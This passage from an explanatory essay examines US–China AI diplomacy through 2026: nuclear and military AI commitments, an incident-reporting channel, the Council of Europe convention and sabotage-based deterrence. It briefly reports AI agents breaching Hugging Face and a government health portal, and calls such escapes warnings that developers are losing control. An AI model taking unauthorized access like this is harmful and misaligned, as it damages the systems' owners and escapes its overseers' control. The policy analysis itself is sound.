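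Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in Peru that November that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, an AI system could still interpret the radar signals that persuade a president to launch. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it didn't seem very interested.

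That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Donald Trump visited China in May. The two presidents then agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.

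US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. At the summit that followed, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.)

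Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. On AI, the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It quotes no promise about military AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

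Bessent said more specifically on television that day that the presidents had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement from the summit included this.

The second round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government seems to have published a result by late November.

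### What each commitment requires

The table applies the four questions to these commitments and to the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

| Commitment | What it limits | How anyone checks | How soon cheating would come to light | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Nuclear launches that no human has decided on | No agreed method | Perhaps never, since command systems are secret | No agreed response |
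| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Nothing | The only duty is to meet | Immediately, if one side stays away | The talks end |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Nothing, though each side should warn the other | No agreed method | When the victim traces the incident by itself | No agreed response |
| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | Major military actions by AI alone | No agreed method | Perhaps only during a war | No agreed response |
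| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI uses that violate human rights or undermine democracy | Members' own reports and national oversight bodies | Whenever a regulator, court or victim finds it | Remedies under national law, and discussion among members |

Only the two military commitments restrict what the American and Chinese governments themselves may do with AI, and neither includes any means of verification. None of the five would stop a company or a state from training a superintelligence.

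The understanding on military AI is also vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. If an officer launched a thousand drones and software then chose every target, that would meet the second standard but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

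Inspectors would find it hard to check compliance with even a precise rule. A weapon that needs an officer's permission may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement in minutes. A military that intends to comply might also gradually come to break the spirit of the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

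The commitment may still have some value because it gives officers in both countries a reason to object when somebody proposes to automate a decision. The two presidents gave up very little by making it, which is probably why they could agree.

### What a warning channel would need

An incident channel is meant for cases like one Christopher LaRoche described in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, which is quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. AI agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other, and the second country has to decide whether this is an accident or an attack. LaRoche thought it unclear how either government would reassure the other.

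Such accidents have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, officials there might have suspected American intelligence agencies of the breach.

The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms. But harmless escapes also matter for existential risk, because they may be the only warning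 that developers are losing control of their systems.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A government might report an attack by criminals but is unlikely to report one it carried out itself.

Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on warnings it receives. Even then, warnings could arrive late. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and that it realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had then told the US government immediately, and the US government had immediately told China, the warning would still have arrived a week after the attack ended. A government under attack might have retaliated by then.

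Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Requiring companies to report accidents may help a treaty mainly by making them keep better records and by giving officials on both sides practice in judging a rival's technical claims. This would still be far from verification, because each government would decide what to disclose.

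### Why the talks have not gone further

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Trump announced the joint guardrails a day later. He may see no contradiction, since guardrails agreed by two presidents are different from a worldwide regulator. The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid his objection to globalist regulation by putting Washington and Beijing in charge, but it would require Trump to halt the industry he wants to promote.

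Many American officials also think the first country to build AGI will win everything. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they believed the United States had to speed up to win.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to permit talks. Such confidence also gives a leader less reason to accept limits. But Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

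The Chinese government's aims are less clear. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, said Beijing sees several races instead of one and concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. Sullivan agreed that Chinese officials were less preoccupied with AGI than Americans were. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, was skeptical. He said China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice, and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up.

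China would negotiate differently under each of these accounts. If it isn't trying to build AGI, it would give up little by halting, but it might ask why it should admit inspectors to stop an American race. If it is trying and falling behind, a halt would protect it from losing but could also keep it in second place, so it might demand access to chips in return. Some Americans fear this second bargain because they believe China obtained concessions as the weaker party when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration about cyberattacks.

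Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described a suspicion in Washington that China's focus on applications might conceal "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Inspections could reduce that suspicion, and they might end the race if it is a trust dilemma. But a visit to a declared site is unlikely to satisfy someone who already believes in a hidden programme.

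The dispute over chips may be making verification harder. The American government tightened its restrictions again on November 16, including those on foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was developing its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If export controls push China into building a complete supply chain, inspectors who track chips will need access to Chinese factories as well.

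### A convention and a forum

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty is legally binding on its members, but its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

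Members must assess the risks of AI systems, make sure victims of violations have remedies, and consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with human rights. They report to one another on what they have done, but a member that doubts another's compliance can't send inspectors.

The convention exempts most activities that would matter for superintelligence. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. It doesn't cover national defence at all. Research on systems that aren't yet in use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A military laboratory in a member state could therefore build a superintelligence without breaking the convention, and a private one could probably do much of the development before the convention applied.

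The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. None did so in the first year. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it under a president who rejects global regulation, and China has not signed.

The United Nations includes both countries but has agreed on much less. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. It scheduled the dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI.

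Bostrom pointed out in 2019 that governments need time to understand a danger before they negotiate, and such a panel could help with this. If American and Chinese scientists signed the same assessment, their governments would find it harder to dismiss the risk as foreign propaganda. But an assessment is useful only to a government willing to act on it, and the American delegation told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

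### Calls from the industry

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from people who build AI. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

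Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could learn things that satellites and power meters would not detect, and they might help develop methods for treaty inspectors. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen under an American company's voluntary promise, which the company could withdraw.

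On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Executives who make these warnings continue to develop advanced AI. Skeptics may suspect they want rules that would hold back competitors. Another explanation is that they face the same pressure to race as governments do.

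### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Wang had earlier helped to develop an alternative to a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain decisive power through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

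The sabotage could begin with hackers or insiders covertly spoiling a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data center's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centers are vulnerable and no government would stand by while a rival achieved permanent dominance.

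The main attraction is that nobody has to sign anything. Deterrence might also work on a government that would cheat on a treaty. Take the government in the earlier example that valued racing alone at 4.5 and mutual restraint at 4. Say that successful sabotage would leave it with only 2. If *q* is the chance that its rival detects and sabotages the project, racing is worth

4.5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*

This is less than 4 once *q* is above 20%. If half of all sabotage attempts succeed, the rival needs only a 40% chance of finding the project in time, much less than the 100% that perfect verification would give.

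A government has to find an AI project before it can sabotage it. It could bomb a large, known data center, but a 1,000-chip site that looks like an ordinary commercial building would be much harder to target. If a model's weights were stolen, there might be no site to attack. Like the strikes on Iran, the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to hide their projects.

Deciding when to strike may be even harder than deciding where. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and the last steps before superintelligence may not look very different from earlier ones. A government that attacks too early may start a war over a data center that was training a harmless system, such as a translation model, but if it waits until it is certain, superintelligence may already exist.

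Ordinary accidents would make these judgements more dangerous. Hackers and runaway agents may leave similar traces when they damage a training run, so a government could mistake an accident for sabotage or excuse sabotage as an accident. The incident channel would therefore be useful under deterrence too.

Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They suggest making the stages of escalation clear, building data centers away from cities, and eventually using AI systems that could inspect a rival's projects without revealing its secrets. So their alternative also depends on seeing what rivals do, and it may not be safe without inspections that only an agreement could provide.
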